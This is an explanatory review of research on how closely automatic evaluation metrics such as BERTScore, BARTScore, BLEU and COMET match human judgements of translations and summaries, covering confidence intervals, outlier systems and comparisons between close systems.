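A metric can correlate almost perfectly with human ratings and still fail to pick the system that people rate highest. Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 artificial systems per language pair by taking each sentence's translation from a randomly chosen real system, and then repeatedly drew 100 of them. BERTScore's F1 and the human raters ranked the same system first in 82% of draws for German but only 17.5% for Czech, although the correlation for Czech over the artificial systems was 0.978. A random pick would match the raters' choice 1% of the time, so BERTScore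 did much better than chance on Czech, but much worse than the correlation would lead one to expect.

On image captions, BERTScore's agreement with human ratings depends on whether one uses its recall, precision or F1 score. One test compared these scores for twelve entries to a 2015 captioning contest with the share of each entry's captions that people judged at least as good as a human-written caption. Pearson's $r$ was 0.888 for recall, 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision, compared with −0.019 for BLEU. Recall probably agreed better than precision because people leave a lot out of captions. If the reference is "a man rides a horse", a caption that adds "on a beach" loses precision even if the beach is in the picture, while its recall hardly changes.

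These correlations are also imprecise because they come from only twelve systems. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.97 for recall and −0.31 to 0.76 for F1. So the correlation on captions could well be zero for F1, the variant that Zhang and colleagues recommend for general use.

### Two collections of rated summaries

Many of the published figures on how well metrics agree with human ratings of summaries come from two datasets released in 2020. Each covers 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but the two groups of raters answered different questions.

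For *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate each summary that 16 systems wrote for randomly chosen articles. Every rater gave 1 to 5 points for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, for a total of 12,800 sets of ratings. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts', so Fabbri and colleagues tested metrics against the experts' scores only. The experts did not agree well at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). Alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited their most divergent scores and could see the other experts' scores.

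The human ratings in the other collection, REALSumm, cover only which facts from a reference summary each system's summary contains. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, split each reference summary into short facts, about ten on average. Four crowd workers then marked which of these facts appeared in each summary from 25 systems. In one example, a system's summary of a football match contained seven of the reference's 13 facts, which included that Bayern Munich beat Porto and that a player led the celebrations with a megaphone. For each article, the researchers discarded the work of the person who disagreed most often with the majority. That left 7,742 of 10,000 annotations, with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.66.

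REALSumm therefore measures how much of the reference a summary covers. A summary loses nothing there for adding a false statement.

### BARTScore on the same summaries

Yuan and colleagues used both collections and an older one, Newsroom, which has 60 articles and seven systems. The table shows Spearman correlations for single summaries. The BARTScore results are for the version with extra training on news summaries. The paper calls SummEval's consistency and relevance "factual accuracy" and "informativeness".

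| Collection and quality | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | 0.167 | 0.284 | 0.448 |
| SummEval, factual accuracy | 0.160 | 0.110 | 0.382 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.115 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| SummEval, informativeness | 0.326 | 0.312 | 0.356 |
| REALSumm, coverage | 0.498 | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| Newsroom, informativeness | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.616 |

BARTScore is clearly ahead on the first three qualities and only slightly ahead on informativeness. ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the reference, does best on REALSumm. That makes sense, since REALSumm's human scores are also based on what a summary shares with the reference.

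Part of BARTScore's lead on SummEval comes from extra training on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the same kind of text that SummEval contains. Without that training, BARTScore drops to 0.322, 0.311, 0.248 and 0.264 on the four SummEval qualities, and BERTScore beats it on the last.

BARTScore's Newsroom result, apparently its best, may partly reflect its preference for copied text. Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis*, point out that Newsroom mixes systems that copy sentences from the article with systems that write their own, and that people gave the copying systems 3.85 on average and the others 2.5. The planted-error tests showed that BARTScore's source-to-candidate score rewards copying, so it would agree with people on these systems even if it measured nothing else. Yuan and colleagues themselves remark that the seven systems are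 easy to tell apart.

### Copying as a hidden explanation

The same thing seems to happen in SummEval when whole systems are compared. Fabbri and colleagues computed Kendall's $\tau$ between each metric's average scores for the systems and the experts' average ratings, with 11 reference summaries per article. They also included simple statistics, such as the average length of the passages a summary copies from its article.

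| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

BERTScore's recall has a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of consistency. The length of the copied passages correlates just as well without needing a reference, and it also comes close to recall on the other three qualities. Systems that only extract sentences scored between 4.97 and 4.99 out of 5 for consistency, because a sentence copied from the article rarely contradicts it. In this pool, a metric's correlation with consistency therefore at least partly reflects copying rather than the detection of factual errors, and it may not carry over to current systems,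 which mostly write their own sentences.

With 16 systems, a metric unrelated to quality would still have a correlation with human ratings outside the range from −0.36 to 0.36 about one time in twenty, by chance. Only three of BERTScore's twelve correlations in the table are outside that range.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the ranking of metrics depends on the data. MoverScore was one of the two best metrics on summaries from two contests in 2008 and 2009. On REALSumm, ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, agreed with human ratings much better than MoverScore did. For systems that extract sentences, MoverScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.74 on single summaries and 0.05 on system averages, although correlations are usually higher there.

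A metric can order individual summaries correctly and still be unreliable for comparing systems. Suppose system A's summaries cover eight facts and B's cover four on half the articles, and the reverse on the other half. A metric that detects this difference will order the two summaries of every article correctly. But the systems cover the same number of facts on average, so even a slight bias towards A's style would give A the higher score. Extractive systems choose from the same sentences, so their averages are probably nearly equal too.

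### Factual accuracy, conversation and text from data

Yuan and colleagues also tested the metrics on factual accuracy alone. In one test, a metric had to score a correct summary sentence above an incorrect one about the same source text. The news version of BARTScore did so 83.6% of the time, almost as often as people (83.9%), and BERTScore did so 71.3% of the time. Another test used summaries whose sentences people had judged correct or incorrect. For 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Pearson's $r$ with these judgments was 0.735 for BARTScore and 0.576 for BERTScore. For 239 summaries from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the figures fell to 0.184 and 0.024.

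The CNN and Daily Mail results alone overstate how useful both metrics are for checking facts. Goyal and Durrett found that summarisers trained on XSum's BBC articles mostly go wrong by inventing content. Such content can be fluent, plausible and on topic. The XSum summaries also came from a version of BART. If BART invents a detail because it is probable, a metric that uses BART's probabilities is unlikely to penalise it much.

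Metrics do little better when a system has to turn given facts, such as a restaurant's price range and location, into a sentence. Averaged over three such datasets, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.156 for ROUGE-1, 0.193 for BERTScore and 0.228 for BARTScore, and the best variant of BARTScore reached 0.270. An earlier paper, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, also found only weak agreement when it compared 21 metrics with human ratings of three systems that do this kind of task. How well each metric did varied with the dataset and the system. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *Data-driven Natural Language Generation*, attributed much of the problem to the reference texts. Metrics treat a reference as correct and complete, but references collected from crowd workers are often neither.

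Metric scores agreed less with human ratings for conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) used metrics borrowed from translation to compare a program's reply with the single reply a person had given. The scores correlated very weakly with human judgments on Twitter conversations and not at all on technical conversations about Ubuntu. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) gives the huge range of acceptable replies as one reason. BERTScore, a later metric, still had low agreement with people on chats in Sheng and colleagues' comparison.

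A metric built on human criteria can still agree poorly with human ratings on another task. In the study by Ni'mah and colleagues, UniEval's average correlation with human ratings was 0.341 on summaries and 0.298 on dialogue, but 0.006 on controlled generation, where a system must write about a given topic or in a given mood.

### How uncertain the correlations are

Papers usually report a correlation as a single number, as if another set of systems and articles would have given the same one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, worked out how much it could vary. Their method, a form of bootstrapping, goes like this:

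1. Put the metric's scores in a grid with one row per system and one column per article, and the human scores in a second grid of the same shape.
2. Draw rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as before. Some systems will now occur twice and others not at all. Do the same with the columns, and use the same rows and columns for both grids.
3. Compute the correlation between the new grids.
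4. Repeat this many times and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. What remains is the 95% interval.

For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the confidence interval for the system-level $\tau$ runs from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 may therefore put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order, and random ordering would get about 50% wrong. Deutsch and colleagues doubt that the true value lies at either end, but most values in between remain plausible on SummEval. Other metrics also had wide intervals, so the uncertainty isn't specific to ROUGE-2. On the 2008 contest data, which has 58 systems, the ROUGE-2 interval was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

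To check the method, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and the articles into random halves, computed an interval from one half and looked at whether the correlation in the other half fell inside it. Over 1,000 splits, it did so 98% of the time on SummEval and 94% on REALSumm, close to the intended 95%. When they resampled only the articles and kept the systems fixed, these figures fell to 70% and 68%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from which systems are in the pool, and rating another thousand articles from the same 16 systems would leave much of it in place.

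Metrics correlated more strongly with human ratings on REALSumm than on SummEval, and the confidence intervals were narrower. Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to the choice of articles. Bhandari and colleagues chose REALSumm's articles to span the range of metric scores, which probably makes the summaries easier to tell apart. SummEval's articles are a random sample, so they are more like real use.

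Some of the noise is easy to remove by running the metric on every article in the test set, 11,490 in this case, and not just the 100 that people rated. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Deutsch, Dror and Roth found that this shortened the confidence intervals by 51% on average on SummEval and by 16% on REALSumm, with the systems held fixed. The human ratings were still noisy. When they ranked the systems by human scores on two random draws of 100 articles, the two rankings agreed with each other at a $\tau$ of only about 0.8 to 0.85. Even a perfect metric would therefore fall short of 1 in such a test, so some of a metric's apparent failure is noise in the ratings.

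### The picture in 2025 and 2026

Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed how researchers had validated the main metrics and concluded that the reported correlations usually don't justify using a metric for general purposes. The developers of each metric reported good agreement with human ratings, but the correlations aren't comparable because each team chose its own tasks, datasets, correlation coefficient and level of analysis. BERTScore was tested on translation, captions and paraphrases, and ROUGE on the summarisation contests of 2001 to 2003.

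When other researchers repeated the tests, the results varied with the dataset, the quality of the systems, and the raters. In a study of computer-written weather forecasts, most metrics agreed better with lay readers than with experts. One study found that metrics were better at measuring whether a text conveys the right content than whether it is fluent, while another found the opposite. In a 2022 comparison, people preferred summaries by the language model GPT-3, but metrics that compare a summary with a reference tended to rank the summaries in the opposite order.

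Oliva and colleagues made no new measurements, and a review that collects disagreements will naturally make the findings look inconsistent. But it is hard to dispute their narrower point that a correlation measured on one task with one kind of rater may not hold for other tasks or raters.

*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* compares 32 metrics with human ratings of texts rewritten in the style of a given sample, in ten languages. Three people rated each rewrite on how well it matched the style, whether it stayed true to the original facts, whether it included content from the style sample, and how usable it was. The metrics included simple string comparisons, sentence vectors and language-model judges, but not BERTScore or BARTScore.

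The best average Spearman correlation with human ratings over all four qualities was 0.56. The best metric reached 0.76 for leaked content, but no metric got above 0.40 for style. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest judges in the study, got 0.07 for style, while Gemma 4, a much smaller open model, got 0.39. The raters agreed about style nearly as much as about factual accuracy (alpha of 0.76 and 0.79), so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations for style.

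The study also makes a case against relying on correlations at all. LaBSE, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector, had a correlation of 0.07 with style when averaged over the languages. In most languages the correlation was positive, but in Frisian and Japanese it was strongly negative, and the two cancelled out. To get around this, the researchers trained a small model for each language and quality to predict the human rating from the metric's score, and then measured

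$$\Psi = \frac{E_0 - E_m}{E_0 - E_H}.$$

Here $E_m$ is the average error of these predictions on texts the small model had not seen, $E_0$ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and $E_H$ is the error of one human rater measured against the other two. A metric with no useful information gets 0, and one that predicts the consensus as well as a single rater gets 1.

On this scale LaBSE reached 0.43 for style and beat the strongest judges, and a combination of all the metrics reached 0.78. So a metric with a low correlation may still contain information. But extracting that information took human ratings for every language and every quality, and collecting those ratings is much of the work that the metric was supposed to save.

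### Why translation looks better, and what "weak" means

Much of the metrics' good reputation comes from machine translation. At WMT 2019, their system-level correlations with human ratings averaged about 0.9 for German to English. On the summarization dataset SummEval, Deutsch and colleagues estimated ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings at about 0.6 for systems and 0.3 for individual summaries.

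Metrics agree with human ratings more closely in translation mainly because good translations of a sentence resemble each other more than good summaries or good replies do. Translation also has a yearly contest, WMT, with many systems and many ratings, and developers have used that data to build metrics as well as to test them. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used WMT ratings to choose which model layers BERTScore uses.

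On single texts, however, translation loses most of its lead. Yuan and colleagues measured an average $\tau$ of 0.317 for both BERTScore and the news version of BARTScore on seven language pairs from 2019. This means each metric put about 66 of every 100 pairs of translations in the same order as human raters did, compared with 50 from guessing. The high figures for whole systems come from averaging each system's scores over a large test set and then comparing systems that often differ a lot.

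How strong a correlation needs to be depends on its use. When choosing the better of two summaries of one article, a $\tau$ of 0.3 means a wrong choice about one time in three, which is too often for most uses where a single text matters. The same $\tau$ can be good enough for comparing systems if the errors are random, because random errors average out over many texts, but errors that favour one system remain however many texts are scored.

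A $\tau$ of 0.3 over system averages is poor. With 16 systems, a metric unrelated to human ratings would often score in that range. A $\tau$ of 0.6 is respectable, but a metric at that level still ranks one pair of systems in five in the opposite order from human raters, mostly the pairs closest in quality.

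## Why agreement weakens when two systems are close in quality

Metrics most often misorder systems that are close in quality, and these are the comparisons researchers most need them for, such as a new system against a slightly older one. A single weak system in the pool can make the correlation with human judgments high despite these mistakes.

### How one bad system raises the correlation

Suppose four translation systems have average human ratings $x_i$ of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and BLEU scores $y_i$ of 31, 28, 31 and 30 (the numbers are invented). Pearson's coefficient is

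$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

and for these four systems it is exactly 0. Now add a fifth system with a human rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 10. The coefficient jumps to 0.99. The fifth system lies so far from both averages that it contributes 403 of the 504 in the numerator. It also drags both averages down, which leaves the other four systems above average on both scales. Yet BLEU is no better at ordering those four than it was before.

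Kendall's $\tau$ changes less, but it still rises from −0.17 to 0.30 because the fifth system adds four easy pairs, all of which BLEU orders correctly.

In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) repeatedly drew ten systems at random from the 22 that translated English to German in the 2019 round of WMT. Two of the 22 were far worse than the rest. Whenever the draw included the worst system, every metric the researchers examined had a correlation above 0.97 with the human ratings.

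They then removed outliers with a fixed rule:

1. Find the median of the systems' human scores, and each system's distance from that median.
2. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483. The result is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and the factor makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve.
3. For each system with human score $s$, compute $z = (s - \text{median})/\text{MAD}$, and drop the system if $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

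In the invented example, the median is 71 and the distances from it are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 31. Their median is 1, so the MAD is 1.483. The bad system gets a $z$ of −20.9 and the best one gets 1.3. The more familiar method, based on the mean and standard deviation, would have missed the outlier, because the bad system lowers the mean to 65.2 and inflates the standard deviation to 14.1, so its $z$ is only −1.8.

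The rule deliberately ignores the metric's scores. A mediocre system that gets a very high metric score is an outlier on a plot of metric scores against human scores, but it should stay in because it is evidence against the metric.

For English to German, the rule dropped the two bad systems and changed Pearson's $r$ as follows.

| Metric | How it scores a translation | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
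|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | network trained on human ratings | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of BERT vectors to the reference | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| chrF | character sequences shared with the reference | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| TER | number of edits needed to reach the reference | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| BLEU | word sequences shared with the reference | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | similarity of vectors to the source | 0.92 | −0.01 |

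YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 with human ratings came from separating one very bad system from the rest. Among the other 20 systems, its scores had no relation to human ratings. The correlation for another implementation of BLEU in the same contest fell from 0.92 to 0.42, so the choice of software can also matter a lot once clearly bad systems are excluded.

Dropping outliers can also make a metric look better than it is. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without the outlier, a bad system that BLEU had scored too high. Reporting only the second figure would hide that error, so it seems best to report both.

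### Close systems or good systems?

In 2019, WMT's organisers recalculated the correlation between metric scores and human judgements using only the best systems. By the time four systems were left, it had fallen towards zero or below in seven of 18 language pairs. This could mean that metrics fail on high-quality translations.

Mathur and colleagues doubted that metrics get worse as translations get better. They sorted the systems by human score and computed the correlation between metric and human scores for every four consecutive systems. For German to English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. The two groups share three systems, so exchanging one system reversed the result. The correlations showed no consistent trend with quality. Correlations over four systems are too unstable to interpret,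 and the researchers thought that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics do get worse.

*Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) found that metrics were least accurate on individual translations that were poor and became more accurate as quality rose. This suggests that high quality is not what weakens agreement. The paper also found that a metric's accuracy, and even which metric was best, changed with the system that produced the translations.

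Closeness alone is enough to lower a correlation. Suppose that a metric's score for each system is its true quality plus an error that varies from system to system with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true quality of the systems in the pool has a standard deviation of $s$, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 2^2}}.$$

| Spread of true quality in the pool ($s$) | Correlation | Chance of ordering two systems one point apart correctly |
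|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 64% |

The metric is equally good in every row. The last column assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A developer comparing two systems one point apart has a 64% chance of identifying the better one, whether the published correlation is 0.98 or 0.45.

### Gains that people don't see

Mathur and colleagues counted how often metrics were wrong about a pair of systems, which a correlation doesn't show. For all 1,362 pairs of systems that had translated between the same languages at WMT 2019, they tested whether the difference in human scores was statistically significant and whether the difference in metric scores was.

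When the BLEU difference between two systems was not significant, human raters judged one system significantly better in half of the pairs. When BLEU showed a significant gain of up to 3 points, raters saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs, and for gains of 3 to 5 points, in about a quarter. Published gains are mostly 1 or 2 points, and human raters confirmed a gain of that size only about half the time.

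Some of those gains may have been real but too small for the human evaluation to detect, since a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two systems are equal. The paper's error rates for BLEU are therefore probably a little too high. This caveat doesn't apply to the differences that people saw and BLEU missed, some of which were large.

These errors make it hard for a conference to set a minimum BLEU gain for accepting papers. A threshold high enough to exclude gains that reflect no real improvement would also exclude most real improvements, and lowering it enough to admit those would leave almost nothing excluded. ChrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM made fewer errors than BLEU, and the real differences they missed were smaller, but Mathur and colleagues think they have the same problem.

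Using several metrics helps less than one might expect, because over half of the wrong decisions by any of the five metrics in this comparison were also made by the other four. Metrics can also be almost uncorrelated. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* reports correlations between the paragraph scores of its five metrics. For English to Bhojpuri, xCOMET's correlations with three of the other four were between −0.01 and 0.05. When metrics disagree this much, whether the new system wins can depend on which one its developers report.

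### Summarisers half a point apart

To find out how large the gains in published summarisation papers usually are, Deutsch and colleagues collected 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 that compared summarisers on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The ROUGE-1 difference between the two best models in each paper ranged from 0.12 to 1.28 points and averaged 0.49.

They then recomputed Kendall's $\tau$ between metric and human scores, using only pairs of systems whose metric scores were close. For ROUGE-1, they could use the typical published gain of 0.5 as the cutoff for a close pair. For BERTScore, the table shows the closest fifth of the pairs, whose scores differed by at most about 0.2 points.

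| Metric and dataset | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

The typical published gain in ROUGE-1 predicts human preference only slightly better than chance on SummEval and no better than chance on REALSumm. BERTScore's correlation with human judgments falls less, but it still drops by almost half for close pairs of systems. QAEval, a metric that generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them, also did much worse on close pairs than on all pairs.

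These figures come from only 24 pairs, a fifth of the 120 that SummEval's 16 systems give. A $\tau$ of 0.08 therefore means that the metric ordered about 13 pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly, and 0.42 means about 17 and 7. Deutsch and colleagues warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions, and that the human ratings may be too noisy to order such similar systems. No metric can correctly order two summarisers that are equally good, but the papers in the survey can't use this as a defence, because they claimed that one system was better.

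In the same data, all three metrics ordered pairs of systems almost perfectly when the two systems' scores were far apart. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that a steady rise in metric scores over several years probably reflects better summaries, although many of the individual increases may not.

### Picking the best of a hundred

A developer who has trained many versions of a model often has to choose between very similar ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar situation when they drew 100 artificial systems at a time. Each artificial system mixed translations from the same set of real systems, so the artificial systems should be closer in quality than the real ones. The table gives the correlation between BERTScore's F1 and human judgments over the artificial systems, and how often the metrics and people ranked the same system first.

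| Translation into English from | Correlation, BERTScore | Best system found, BERTScore | Best system found, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.998 | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Estonian | 0.989 | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| Russian | 0.985 | 26.2% | 22.8% |
| Finnish | 0.983 | 50.1% | 46.1% |
| Chinese | 0.981 | 67.3% | 65.8% |
| Turkish | 0.760 | 14.2% | 9.5% |

BERTScore found the best system about three times as often for Estonian as for Russian, although its correlation is almost the same for both languages. Its lead over BLEU is also small, at most five percentage points. The Turkish result depends on a seemingly minor setting, idf weighting. With it, BERTScore found the best system in 0.4% of draws, less than the 1% expected from a random pick.

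This is a strict test, because choosing the second-best system counts as a failure just like choosing the worst. If the top ten systems are nearly equal in quality, a wrong choice does the developer little harm. It does much more harm when the developer publishes the choice as a finding.

### A lead of 0.003

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem with their own systems in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They built a program that describes how two collections of text differ, for example that one "is about sports", and compared five versions of it on 54 tasks. For each task, they took the highest BERTScore between any of a version's five best descriptions and any human-written description, then averaged each version's scores over the tasks.

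The averages supported what the researchers expected, but the differences were small and hard to interpret. So they also rated all 1,350 descriptions by hand, without knowing which version had produced each one. The last column shows the number of tasks on which at least one description meant mostly the same as a human-written one.

| Version | BERTScore | Tasks with a matching description |
|---|---|---|
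| Large model, fine-tuned, with a step that checks descriptions | 0.930 | 31 of 54 |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned, with the checking step | 0.927 | 22 of 54 |
| Only descriptions memorised from the training list | 0.916 | 5 of 54 |
| Smaller model, not fine-tuned, with the checking step | 0.907 | 11 of 54 |
| Smaller model, not fine-tuned, no checking step | 0.899 | 4 of 54 |

The best and worst versions differ by 0.031 in BERTScore, and an extra check by the researchers found this ordering robust. The top two differ by 0.003, which most readers would treat as a tie, but the hand ratings separate them by nine of 54 tasks. The gap between the second version and the one without fine-tuning is about seven times as large in BERTScore (0.020), but only slightly larger in the hand ratings (11 tasks).

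BERTScore also ranks the version that recites memorised descriptions above the smaller model without fine-tuning, even though the smaller model produced a matching description more than twice as often. The memorised descriptions may have scored well because they were short phrases in the same style as the human ones. The ratings don't all favour the smaller model, though, since the memorising version had slightly fewer tasks on which every description was unrelated to the human ones (23 against 27). The raters were also the researchers, though they didn't know which version had produced each description.

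*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) gives a more recent example. Human raters scored three chatbots' translations into Fongbe, a language of Benin, and gave Gemini 2.20, GPT-4o 1.05 and Claude 1.03. The paper leaves BERTScore out of its analysis because the scores, which lay between 0.832 and 0.884, barely distinguished the systems. BLEU gave Gemini 7.18, Claude 4.97 and GPT-4o 1.87. It ranked Gemini first, as the raters did, but put Claude well ahead of GPT-4o, where the raters had GPT-4o ahead by only 0.02. With three systems, that one swap lowers Spearman's $\rho$ from 1 to 0.5 (the paper gives 1.0, which doesn't fit its own averages).

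### The case for trusting metrics

The strongest evidence in favour of metrics comes from a much larger collection of human ratings. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used 2.3 million ratings, covering 4,380 systems and 101 languages, that Microsoft had collected while deciding which translation systems to release. Paid bilingual annotators rated translations from 0 to 100 against the source, without seeing a reference. Each annotator rated the same number of sentences from every system in a comparison.

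This gave 3,344 pairs of systems. The researchers measured accuracy, meaning how often a metric and the human average favoured the same system. They did so for all pairs, for the 1,717 pairs in which the human difference was statistically significant, and for the 541 of those with weaker significance (a p-value between 0.05 and 0.001). The last column, for pairs without a significant human difference, follows from the first two.

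| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 significant pairs | 541 harder significant pairs | 1,627 non-significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 90.6% | about 70% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% | 81.0% | about 64% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 75.0% | about 61% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 74.3% | about 60% |

When people clearly preferred one system, COMET agreed with them 29 times out of 30, which is good enough for many decisions. BERTScore was wrong about one pair in 13 overall and about one in five of the harder pairs. Where people couldn't reliably tell the systems apart, both metrics were much closer to guessing, though some of those disagreements must come from random variation in the average human ratings.

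A larger lead on the metric was less reliable evidence of better quality than many researchers assume. On 203 pairs of systems, BLEU favored the system that human raters had judged significantly worse. In half of those pairs, the worse system led by more than 1.3 BLEU points, a gain that many papers would report as progress.

Kocmi and colleagues recommend testing whether the difference between two systems' metric scores is significant before trusting it. Ignoring the pairs that failed this test raised BERTScore's accuracy from 78.3% to 87.9%, and COMET's from 83.4% to 95.1%. But people saw a significant difference in 21% of the pairs discarded for BERTScore and 17% of those discarded for COMET, so a developer who followed the test would have missed some real improvements.

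One result in the study shows how a metric can seem reliable because it was used to choose the sample. On 161 pairs in which Microsoft compared a new version of its own system with the previous one, BLEU was the most accurate metric, at 99.4%. On 246 pairs that compared a Microsoft system with another company's, BLEU got 90.7% and COMET 98.4%. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions were worth a human evaluation. Versions that people would have preferred but that scored lower on BLEU never reached the raters, so the sample had few cases where BLEU could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and that the versions selected with BLEU may have been easy to tell apart.

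### How large a lead is large enough

In a follow-up, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, extended the collection to 6,530 pairs and measured how accuracy grows with the size of the metric's lead. They sorted the pairs by lead, computed the accuracy among the 300 pairs nearest to each size, and fitted the curve

$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}},$$

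where $x$ is the lead, $\varphi_1$ is the highest accuracy that the metric can reach and $\varphi_2$ sets how quickly it gets there. The table gives the lead that each metric needs for a given chance that people favour the same system. COMET and COMETKiwi are on a 100-point scale.

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | never |
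| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

On the same curve, a BLEU lead of 0.27 gives no better than a 50% chance that people favour the same system. That figure is partly an artefact, because at a lead of zero the formula gives half of $\varphi_1$, which is below 50% for any metric that can't reach 100%. The larger leads are more informative. For COMET-22, a lead of 0.56 points gives an 80% chance that people favour the same system. That lead is about a third of the one Lavie and colleagues found necessary for an 80% chance of a *significant* human difference.

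The thresholds are averages over very different kinds of comparison. A lead of 2 BLEU points was right about 90% of the time when one system was a new version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the two came from different teams. The 90% may again be partly due to developers choosing versions by BLEU. Kocmi and colleagues therefore advise against ever using BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems. COMETKiwi worked well on both kinds of pair.

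Every metric did worse on newer systems. Between pairs from 2019 to 2021 and pairs from 2022 and 2023, BLEU's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.3% and COMETKiwi's from 84.3% to 74.5%. The researchers suggest this may be because newer systems are closer in quality, but the test sets had also become more varied and the rating method had changed. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the thresholds may not hold for today's translation systems.

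The 2025 round of WMT tested such systems, and the organisers' automatic ranking combined several metrics, including language-model judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that when professional annotators rated the translations, Shy-hunyuan-MT did considerably worse than the top systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall, winning in 14 language pairs.

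## Why testing on more texts does not remove a metric's bias

The automatic ranking that put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 2025 used test sets of about 37,000 words per language pair. Longer test sets would have made the ranking more stable but no closer to the human ranking, because extra texts reduce a metric's random error but not its bias.

### Bias and noise

Suppose that a metric's scores are on the same scale as the human ratings. If $\delta$ is again the true difference between systems A and B, the metric's average lead for A over $n$ test items is

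$$\bar{d} = \delta + b + \varepsilon.$$

The last term, $\varepsilon$, is sampling noise: another set of $n$ items would give a slightly different average. If the lead on single items has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many items halves it. The middle term, $b$, is the metric's bias, which doesn't depend on $n$. If a metric overrates both systems by the same amount, $b = 0$. The bias therefore depends on which two systems are compared, so the same metric can be harmless in one comparison and misleading in another.

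Suppose the true difference is 0.10 in A's favour and $\sigma$ is 1 for both people and metrics. With 100 items, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, as large as the true difference, so people pick the right system 84% of the time. The table gives the chance of picking A for people and for two metrics with different biases.

| Scorer | 100 items | 400 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
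| People, no bias | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Metric with a bias of −0.05 | 69% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Metric with a bias of −0.15 | 31% | 16% | under 0.1% |

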